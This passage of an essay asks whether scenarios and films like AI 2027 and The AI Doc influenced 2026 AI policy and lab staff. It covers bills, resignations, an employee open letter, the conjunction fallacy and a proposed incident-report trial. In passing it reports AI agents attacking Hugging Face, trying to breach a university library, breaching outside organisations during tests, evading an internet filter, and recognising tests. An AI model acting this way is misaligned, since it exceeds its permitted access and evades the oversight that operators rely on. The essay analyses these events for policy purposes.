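Reagan spoke more gently about the Soviet Union in January 1984, and in 1987 he signed a treaty abolishing missiles of that kind. Several things other than the film could explain these changes. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, a NATO exercise that November had apparently alarmed Soviet officials, and Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, wanted an agreement. As with Biden, later accounts exaggerated the film's role. According to a popular anecdote, Reagan sent the director, Nicholas Meyer, a telegram giving the film some credit for the treaty, but Meyer has called the telegram a myth.

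### What the vice president read

In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project had published that April. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause AI development if a system seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might then be "enslaved" to Chinese AI.

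Readers disagree about whether this counts as success. One critic thinks the scenario failed because a race with a Chinese company takes up so much of the plot that Vance came away worried about the race. Another reader replied that officials in Washington had seen new technology as a contest with China for over a decade, so it was remarkable that a vice president did not dismiss a pause outright. Neither can know what Vance would have said if he had never read the scenario.

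The direction of the administration's policy was largely the same in 2026 as before the scenario appeared. Before then, President Trump had revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, and Vance had told a summit in Paris that he was there to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) describes Executive Order 14409, in which the administration rejected "overly burdensome" regulation and ruled out compulsory licensing of new models, though it included some measures on national security. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Trump told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence". He also ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound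 fake.

There is one sign that the administration's view has changed. Axios' *First look*, a July 2026 article about a later proposal from the same group, says that the administration "just came around to the idea of AI safety". But this was over a year after Vance's interview, and by then Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected customers. Mythos gave officials reason to be nervous even if they had never heard of *AI 2027*.

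The cognitive scientist Marcus argues in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the scenario influenced policy for the worse. He says that Washington has built its whole policy around the imminent arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can), and that many of the scenario's talking points became Washington's. In his view, such stories are practically marketing for the companies that want to build AGI fastest. If he is right, the scenario helped speed up the race it warned against. But officials could have heard the same talking points from the companies, and this administration preferred speed before the scenario existed.

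### The cost of a date in the title

Marcus was writing because Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, had said that progress was slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario. According to Marcus, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was furious and felt he had believed a false story. Marcus had called *AI 2027* "a work of fiction, not a work of science" when it came out, though he gave it a very small chance of coming true.

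The group says it always gave a range of probabilities, which defends the forecast better than the title. One of its writers had a median estimate of 2028, so by his estimate 2027 would probably end without an intelligence explosion, making the title look wrong.

Kokotajlo (2026) told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that there was about a 50 per cent chance that AI companies would automate their own research by the end of 2028 (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). This is hard to reconcile with Marcus's statement that Kokotajlo no longer expected AGI this decade. Either Kokotajlo had since moved his estimate earlier again, or Marcus had overstated how much later he had moved it.

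It is difficult to say how much credibility the scenario lost because of its date. Krishnan's anger is one person's reaction, relayed by a critic of the scenario. Krishnan also worked for an administration that opposed slowing down anyway, so he may never have trusted the scenario. The Senate subcommittee still wanted to hear from Kokotajlo, but its chairman, Josh Hawley, was already investigating the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and that may have prompted the invitation more than *AI 2027* did. Kokotajlo's testimony also drew on the attack, which was a real event. He said that companies with automated research would have swarms of agents hundreds of times larger.

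In July 2026 the group published another essay with a year in it, 2040. The group wants governments and companies to delay superintelligence until then, so events can't prove this date wrong as they could a prediction. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending what would be good "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen".

### *The AI Doc* and the bills of 2026

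Vance said he had read *AI 2027*, but none of the lawmakers quoted below said *The AI Doc* had influenced them. Any argument that the film did so has to rely on timing.

The film premiered at the Sundance festival on 27 January, opened in American cinemas on 27 March and reached the streaming service Peacock on 15 May, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Un documentar nou pe Netflix arată „care-i faza” cu AI-ul* (2026). On 3 March, before the cinema release, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "Less Hype, More Help", which focused on health care and robotics rather than doomsday scenarios, as Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026) describes. On 16 April, after the release, members of a House subcommittee voiced their fears at a roundtable, and one of them asked about humanity's destruction.

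These dates alone don't show that the film had an effect. The two events involved different members in different chambers, and the organisers of the Senate hearing had chosen a title that discouraged talk of doom. Many people at the roundtable also spoke about Mythos, which Anthropic had announced shortly before. The only reference to fiction in AP's report was positive about AI. Representative Eric Burlison called a company that used AI to automate its factories the closest thing to *Star Trek* he had ever seen.

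At the same roundtable, Representative Eli Crane asked whether anyone on the panel believed, "in any way", that the AI race might be engineering our own destruction, which was roughly what Reagan had asked Vessey. Robert Atkinson, who runs a technology think tank, did not think AI would kill us but wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. Another panellist warned that the country could lose its competitive edge. Vessey could send someone to check how secure the computers were, but Crane got several opinions, and a legislator in that position can pick whichever one suits them.

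On 16 September, the day after the film arrived on Netflix, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, tried to pass a bill requiring AI companies to have a "kill switch" for rogue systems. *What Are the Odds?* (Becker, 2026), published on the conservative site RedState, linked the two events in its headline. The timing could easily have been a coincidence, because kill switches were already a popular idea. Two representatives had introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, WLRN reports, and Trump had said he favoured such switches, according to the Hindustan Times. The Netflix release can't explain proposals made before it, though a sponsor could have seen the film in a cinema.

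What sponsors say about their own proposals is more informative. The table lists five proposals from September and October 2026.

| Sponsors | Proposal | Case or image they used |
|---|---|---|
| Gottheimer and Lawler, US House | Standards for tracking and controlling AI agents | The Hugging Face attack |
| Sanders and Casar, US Congress | Ban on superintelligence | Messages between the agents in that attack |
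| Kennedy, US Senate | Compulsory kill switch | *The Terminator* |
| Torrez and Serrato, New Mexico | Risk assessments and incident reports | An OpenAI system's attempt to breach a university library |
| Josh Becker, California Senate | Minimum spending on safety research | A plane with a 10 per cent chance of crashing |

Only Kennedy named a film. He said anyone selling an AI that could turn into "an independent species, like the 'Terminator'" must be able to shut it down, according to RedState's *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled* (2026). *The Terminator* came out in 1984, so it can't explain why the senator acted in one particular week in September, though it may have shaped how he pictured the danger. He more likely mentioned it as a quick way to describe a rogue AI to people who had never read about one. The reference also gave a hostile writer something to mock. Senator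 Rand Paul blocked the bill, saying it would be crazy to regulate a whole industry in a day.

The California senator's example is even further from a narrative. KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026) reports that he asked whether people would want to board a plane with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. The question has no characters or events. It makes a probability easier to feel, which is closer to what a well-presented statistic does.

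The best case for a story influencing an AI proposal comes from New Mexico, and it involves a true story. In May 2026 an OpenAI system tried to break into the University of New Mexico's digital library. The university and the state's justice department learned of it only in September, from a New York Times article. On 1 October Attorney General Raúl Torrez and state representative Linda Serrato announced a bill that would require companies to report such incidents within 24 hours. They cited the library case as a reason, according to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general and state lawmaker announce push to rein in* (2026), and Serrato stressed the need for penalties for companies that delay reporting.

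Here the exposure came before the proposal, the sponsors gave it as a reason, and the remedy fits the problem in the story. The sponsors may also have changed course, since in the previous session they had backed legislation on deepfakes and other AI content. But other causes were also at work. Torrez spoke of "too many public revelations", so this was one incident among several, and he and Serrato modelled their proposal partly on measures in California and New York. They might have written much the same bill without the library incident. The incident may have mattered most for getting attention in New Mexico, because a rogue AI had targeted a local institution. Officials in Spohn and colleagues' experiment also cared whether a programme would suit their own setting. The bill does not go before the legislature until January, so for now the sponsors have only made a public commitment to it.

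A proposal can also resemble a story without coming from it. Casar told reporters that the superintelligence bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. The same process drives the plot of *AI 2027*. But less than two weeks earlier, in an interview for WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026), the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had called AI that makes itself more intelligent the scariest prospect. The sponsors could have taken the idea from him, from the scenario or from one of the many researchers who discuss it.

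One sponsor, Representative Yassamin Ansari, did change her emphasis during the year. At the April roundtable she raised the use of AI in the war with Iran, AI's energy consumption and its effects on the climate. In September she was among the lawmakers who introduced the ban, and The Standard quotes her calling for it to be at the top of the Democratic agenda "on day 1". *The AI Doc* was available for almost all of that time, but so was a great deal of alarming news, and she may already have had the worries behind the ban in April without mentioning them. An interviewer could ask her what changed.

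In Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026), the campaigners behind the film hope for public pressure that "shifts culture, law, and incentives". On this theory, worried viewers would press their representatives, and a senator could sponsor a bill without having seen the film. Public worry was high by late September. ABC15's *Sen. Mark Kelly talks about AI concerns and possible solutions* cites a Politico survey in which 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. A single survey doesn't show whether that share had risen or whether the film raised it. To find out, researchers would need to repeat the question and compare areas, as Jacobsen did for Al Gore's film.

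### Briefings and their success rates

Some campaigners go straight to legislators without waiting for the public. In February 2025, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, brought research teams to a House office building to give live demonstrations of advanced AI. The group called the event unprecedented in *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress* (2025). A demonstration gives attendees a first-hand story to tell, though it is not itself a narrative. Counting visitors would measure only engagement, not whether officials acted differently.

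ControlAI, a campaign group based in Britain, publishes figures on actions that are closer to a decision. By its own count, it had briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians by May 2025, including members of the Lords and the devolved legislatures. By December, more than 100 had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Public support of this kind carries some political risk, and the group can name its supporters, so this is good evidence that parliamentarians will put their names to a warning about AI.

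The signatures are weaker evidence that the briefings persuaded parliamentarians, because there is no comparison group. Parliamentarians who accept a meeting about extinction are probably more open to the idea than those who ignore the invitation. Some would have signed after reading an email, and others may have signed because colleagues did. A briefing also combines arguments, expert opinion, examples and a request made in person, so even if it works, the story in it may have had very little effect.

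A group that holds this many meetings could learn more, with almost no extra effort, by randomising their order. Suppose 120 parliamentarians agree to a briefing, and the group picks 60 at random to meet in spring and meets the rest in autumn. By summer, 24 of the first 60 and 15 of the second have signed its statement. The comparison suggests that the briefings added about nine signatures, fewer than the 24 a press release would credit to them.

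With only 120 people, even that difference could be due to chance, so the group would have to combine several rounds. It could then draw lots again to decide which parliamentarians hear a story and which hear the same facts without one. ControlAI's staff already hold these meetings, so they would only need to prepare a second set of notes.

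## AI lab staff and other technical professionals

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether stories change what AI lab employees do at work, though AI companies could run randomised trials on their own staff, much as ControlAI could on parliamentarians. The closest evidence comes from interviews, the reasons employees give when they resign or sign open letters, and experiments on other professionals.

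### Novels and careers

For *What AI researchers read*, Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty AI researchers in the United Kingdom about their leisure reading. They identified six areas where literature plays a role: career choice, research focus, community formation, science communication, ethical thinking, and ideas about how technology and society might develop together.

The study was a pilot, and it can't show how often literature affects these decisions. A researcher who read robot novels as a child may have chosen AI because of them, or she may have read them because machines already fascinated her. To tell the difference, we would also need to interview people who read the same novels and chose other careers. The interviews were about reading, which may have encouraged people to give books too much credit. People also don't always notice what has influenced them, so they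 may have given books too little.

*A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI* (Wiscomb, 2021) uses the papers of Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, to argue that literature influenced his life and work. Documents from the time don't depend on memory, but Simon is only one person, and his papers can't show what he would have done without the books.

A story that draws people into the field doesn't necessarily make AI safer. In the podcast *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), Kokotajlo says the founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind thought superintelligence could lead to utopia or to human extinction. He thinks these ideas are part of the reason so many people joined. A campaigner who warns lab staff about extinction may therefore be telling them something they already believed when they joined.

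### Why Kokotajlo and Coxon left

Kokotajlo was writing about the future of AI before he worked at a lab. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, OpenAI hired him a year after he published a scenario called "What 2026 Looks Like". He left in April 2024, explaining that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would "behave responsibly around the time of AGI", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo*. The Decoder reports that he later co-signed a letter to California's governor in which the signers said they had joined OpenAI to make its systems safe and resigned because they no longer trusted it. By his own account, working at OpenAI changed his opinion of the company.

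Kokotajlo also refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI. According to The Decoder, he said this meant giving up money equal to at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. OpenAI later said it would not take equity from people who refused to sign, but he could not have counted on that when he decided. He had far more to lose than participants in the donation experiments.

He was one of many who left. He estimated that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on long-term risks had gone by August 2024 (Fortune, 2024). Some may have left because colleagues did, but they had all worked for the same company and could also have reached the same conclusion separately. Steven Adler, a safety lead who announced his exit in January 2025, said he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of development and wondered whether humanity would survive long enough for him to raise a family. He also argued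 that even a lab that wants to be responsible faces competitors that can cut corners (Fortune, 2025).

Jacob Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of its shares. He kept his equity in OpenAI, so he gave up only part of what he stood to gain from the industry. Unlike Kokotajlo, he said he had not personally seen his latest employer compromise on safety to stay ahead.

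One of his reasons came from his own work, where models had begun to recognise when researchers were testing them. He also argued that competition would push companies to skip safety checks, and cited the recent cyber incidents. Colleagues may also have influenced him. In his announcement, quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, he wrote that executives and senior researchers who sound sensible in the press "express fear privately".

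Coxon did not cite a film or a published scenario, but he used a small scenario to persuade others. *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, quotes him urging lab researchers to think about what the next few years would really feel like. He asked whether they would want to start training a superintelligent system without properly understanding its mind.

One colleague's response suggests why fear alone may not make people leave. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. The two men apparently agreed about much of the danger, but Coxon quit, while Hubinger was still employed there when he replied. Someone who thinks her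 work makes a dangerous company safer has a reason to stay, and a frightening story could even make that reason seem stronger. To persuade her to leave, a campaigner would have to convince her that staying doesn't help.

Stories might still affect staff who know the arguments but don't feel their force. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply taken in the risks. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote the same week that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). In Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiments, reading a story made distant risks feel closer but had no clear effect on what people thought should be done.

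### The signers' reasons

Before he resigned, Coxon signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter by employees of leading AI companies. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They did not call for an immediate slowdown, and a policy expert who had spoken to many of them said they did not want a pause now (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

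On 28 July, akrolsmir (2026) copied the signatures in *Pacing the Frontier*. The copy lists 1,134 signers, 70 of whom added a comment. The table roughly counts what those comments mention, and one comment can appear in several rows.

| Mentioned in the comment | Comments |
|---|---|
| Competition or a race | About 20 |
| Something the signer had seen in their own work | At least 6 |
| Showing others how many people agree | 3 |
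| The Hugging Face attack | 1 |
| A film, novel or published scenario | 0 |

The signers' most common argument was that no company or country can safely slow down alone. This was also the letter's argument, so some signers may have been repeating what they had just read. The comments about work are more distinctive. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that models do more of the work every month. His colleague Alex Cloud told readers a very short story from his own experience. He wrote his own code a year ago, and now he gives instructions to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which runs experiments for him.

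Other signers used examples from history. One mentioned the treaty that protected the ozone layer, and another mentioned the Manhattan Project scientists who feared a nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere. These examples are closer to narratives, but the signers may have picked them to illustrate opinions they already held.

The zero in the last row is weak evidence that fiction had no influence. Only 6 per cent of signers commented, and an engineer who wants governments to take her seriously has good reason not to mention a film. She also might not remember a novel that made rogue AI seem possible twenty years earlier.

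Signing the letter probably carried little risk for most people. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive signed, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape its wording. Still, 267 people signed anonymously, so some apparently saw a risk in giving their names.

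Most employees did not sign. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* uses staff numbers from LinkedIn to estimate that roughly 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees did, compared with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's AI staff. Anthropic may attract people who already worry about AI, and its staff may have felt freer to sign once their chief executive had, so the differences don't show that they had heard better stories or arguments.

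### After the incidents

Gold (2026) points out in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that the letter appeared about a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The attack may have led more people to sign, but the organisers may well have started before the disclosure, because agreeing on a text with several companies takes time.

The connection between incidents and the companies' own pauses is clearer. Altman told reporters that he had felt the Hugging Face attack "viscerally" and that it had forced a pause in training, Axios reports. Three pauses are on record for the summer and autumn of 2026:

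- OpenAI stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, as Axios reported in August.
- Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.
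- OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after an agent in training got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India.

*AI 2027* had been available for 15 months before the first pause, and *The AI Doc* for about four. The timing suggests that incidents mattered more than films or scenarios. However, a company whose agents have just attacked another business has to find the fault and reassure customers and regulators, so it might have paused even if nobody there had a visceral reaction.

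An incident also gives staff both evidence and a story. Suppose an engineer thought there was a 5 per cent chance that agents could escape a particular test environment. If they then escape, she should become certain that it is possible, even if she learns of it from a dull list of log entries. A fictional account of the same escape would give her no such reason to change her estimate.

But she may also hear about the incident from colleagues as a story, with agents that find an opening and engineers who notice too late. This version is easier to remember and may lead her to conclude more than the evidence supports. OpenAI said its models had been extremely focused on solving a cybersecurity test and had concluded that Hugging Face might hold the answers, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Engineers could tell this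 as a story about machines escaping or about a badly designed test. The facts are evidence about both problems, but much weaker evidence about whether a far more capable system would try to kill people.

Fiction could also affect how staff respond to an incident. Someone who has read a scenario about rogue AI may see the escape as a warning, when a colleague would see only a software fault. If so, the scenario might have no visible effect for a year and then help cause a pause. The timing of the pauses can't rule this out.

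### Forecasters and the conjunction fallacy

Kokotajlo has also run exercises in which people spend a couple of hours writing down how they expect AI to develop over the next few decades. He says several participants then decided superintelligence would arrive sooner than they had thought. They had listed the advances they expected soon, left a 15-year gap before superintelligence, and realised they couldn't explain it. Writing a scenario may have exposed a mistake in their earlier forecasts, but it could also have introduced a new one, because events can seem more likely once people have pictured them in detail.

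Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated the second possibility in a 1983 paper on the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. In 1982, they questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland.

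Adding the invasion as a cause more than tripled the average estimate, from 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone to 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together. These estimates can't both be right, because every future that contains both events also contains a suspension, so a suspension for any reason must be at least as likely as the two events together.

Different forecasters answered the two questions, so none of them contradicted themselves. The results also don't show which estimate was further from the truth. The invasion may have made the scenario too believable, or forecasters who heard only about the suspension may have failed to think of what might cause it. In the second case, the scenario would have corrected an estimate that was too low. The same may have happened to Kokotajlo's participants.

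A lab could check for this error by asking for both estimates. Suppose a safety reviewer puts the chance of a serious breach this year at 2 per cent. She then reads a scenario in which a tired engineer switches off monitoring and a breach follows, and gives it a 5 per cent chance. She has to raise the first number or lower the second, and to decide which, she has to think about causes instead of relying on how vivid the scenario is.

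Researchers have often found the conjunction fallacy in other groups, especially students, though nobody appears to have repeated this experiment on professional forecasters. Some critics argue that participants take "probable" to mean something like "plausible", but this is less convincing for analysts who gave percentages. Charness, Karni and Levin found in 2010 that students made the error less often when they were paid for correct answers or could discuss the question with others. Lab staff often discuss important decisions, so a group may catch errors that its members would make alone.

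In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the political scientist Philip Tetlock describes testing scenarios on experts. When the experts imagined in detail how various futures could come about, they tended to give too many of them high probabilities, so their estimates for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100 per cent. The effect was stronger among more flexible thinkers, who were usually the better forecasters. Technical skill may therefore not protect people much against a well-made scenario, and a willingness to consider new possibilities could even make them more susceptible.

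### One patient or a group

Redelmeier and Tversky (1990) gave physicians medical problems in two forms, one about an individual patient and one about a group of similar patients. In one problem, a student was tired and had trouble sleeping and concentrating, and an extra blood test might detect a rare but treatable condition. Physicians were more likely to recommend the test for the individual than for the group. They were also more willing to see an individual in person instead of managing the case by telephone.

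Both forms contained the same medical information, so the experiment did not compare a story with statistics. It suggests that professionals may apply different standards to a single case than to a general rule. Lab staff make both kinds of decision. When they decide whether to release a model, they know its problems and the colleagues who have spent months on it, but when they write a safety policy, they are deciding for models that don't yet exist. An incident involving one model could therefore influence what they do about that model more than it influences the company's rules.

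Later evidence is mixed. In 2006 DeKay and colleagues asked 69 resident physicians and medical students and 99 undergraduates to rank flu vaccines and the option of no vaccine, for either one patient or a group of 1,000. Their preference for vaccination did not differ significantly between the two cases. The study used a different decision from the original and many participants weren't physicians, so it was not an exact replication. The original result may hold for some medical decisions but not others, which makes it a weak basis for predicting what AI engineers would do.

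### A trial inside a laboratory

A large AI company could test stories on its own staff fairly cheaply if it already writes a report after each incident. Outside researchers could run the trial as follows:

1. They choose several real incidents that most staff haven't heard about and write two reports on each. One follows the people involved from the first sign of trouble, and the other arranges the same facts under headings. Both are equally long and make the same recommendations.
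2. They randomly assign whole teams to one version, because colleagues who work together will talk about what they read. A third set of teams reads about an unrelated office matter, which shows whether either report has any effect.
3. A few weeks later, participants review safety files on old models and decide whether to approve release, order more tests or refuse. Half the files contain a serious problem that the company later confirmed.
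4. With permission, the researchers count the safety concerns each team raises through normal channels over the next six months.

The third step can show whether the story improves people's judgement or only alarms them. Readers who order more tests only for the faulty models have become better at noticing problems, while those who order more for every model have only become more cautious. That caution might be worthwhile, but it would also delay safe models.

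Suppose 25 per cent of reviewers order more tests after the plain report and 35 per cent after the story. If every reviewer were independent, researchers would need about 330 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Members of a team tend to think alike, so with teams of eight and a modest similarity between teammates (a correlation of 0.1), they would need about 560 per group. Three such groups would total about 1,700 people, almost a third of Anthropic's staff on the LinkedIn figures, though several labs could share the work. The few executives who make the final decision on releases would still be too few to study this way, so researchers would mainly learn about the people who advise them.

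Using old models avoids putting a real release at risk, but participants will know that nothing depends on their answers. This is why the six-month count matters, even though it will be less precise.

The trial would also need strict ethical limits. Researchers should not present an invented incident as real, because staff who discovered the deception might ignore the next genuine alarm. They also should not withhold an urgent warning from the comparison teams, so the trial would have to use incidents that engineers had already fixed.

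Employees may feel unable to refuse a study their employer supports. They should be able to opt out without their managers knowing, and the company should never see individual answers, since someone who refused to approve a model might worry about her next promotion. The researchers should publish their plan beforehand and their results whatever they find. Otherwise, a company could use the trial to learn how to write incident reports that keep its staff calm.
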